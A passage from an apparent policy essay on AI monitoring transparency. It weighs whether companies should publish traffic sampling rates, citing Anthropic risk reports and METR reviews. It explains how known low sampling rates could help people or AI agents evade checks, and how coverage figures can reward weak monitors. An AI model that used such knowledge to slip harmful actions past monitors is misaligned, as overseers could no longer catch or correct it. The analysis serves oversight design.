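The main argument against publication is that it helps people and agents avoid checks. Someone who knew Anthropic's sampling rates would prefer traffic sampled at 0.2 percent to traffic sampled at 25 percent. If one call shows the harm and the monitor's recall is 0.8, the deterrence formula from inspection games gives a minimum penalty of 4 times the gain at the higher rate and 624 times the gain at the lower one. AI models could also learn the rates if the published text ends up in their training data.

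The ai.rud.is commentary explains that Anthropic responded to this risk by publishing the rates but withholding the specific weaknesses from the public version, to keep them out of search results and training data. That seems sensible, because a published rate of 25 percent doesn't reveal which calls the monitor will read, whereas instructions for disabling the monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it. If publishing a rate of 0.02 percent seems dangerous, raising the rate is usually better than hiding it, because insiders and agents may discover it anyway.

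Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It showed the removed text to the evaluation organisation METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

A headline coverage rate can also create a bad incentive. In the running example, a monitor with a recall of 0.1 that read every run would have 100 percent coverage, but it would catch less harm than the strong monitor does at 20 percent. A company under pressure to report high coverage might choose the weaker monitor. Publishing recall from planted cases alongside coverage would remove most of this incentive, if the cases were realistic.

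Outside reviewers can examine details that the public can't see. METR (2026) received nonpublic evidence for its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, including a version of the report with additional text. Such a review lets a company keep its weaknesses private without being the only judge of them, but its value depends on how much the reviewer is allowed to check.

In METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers can test a company's reasoning from its written account,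 but to confirm its sampling rates they would need to count the traffic themselves and plant their own cases.
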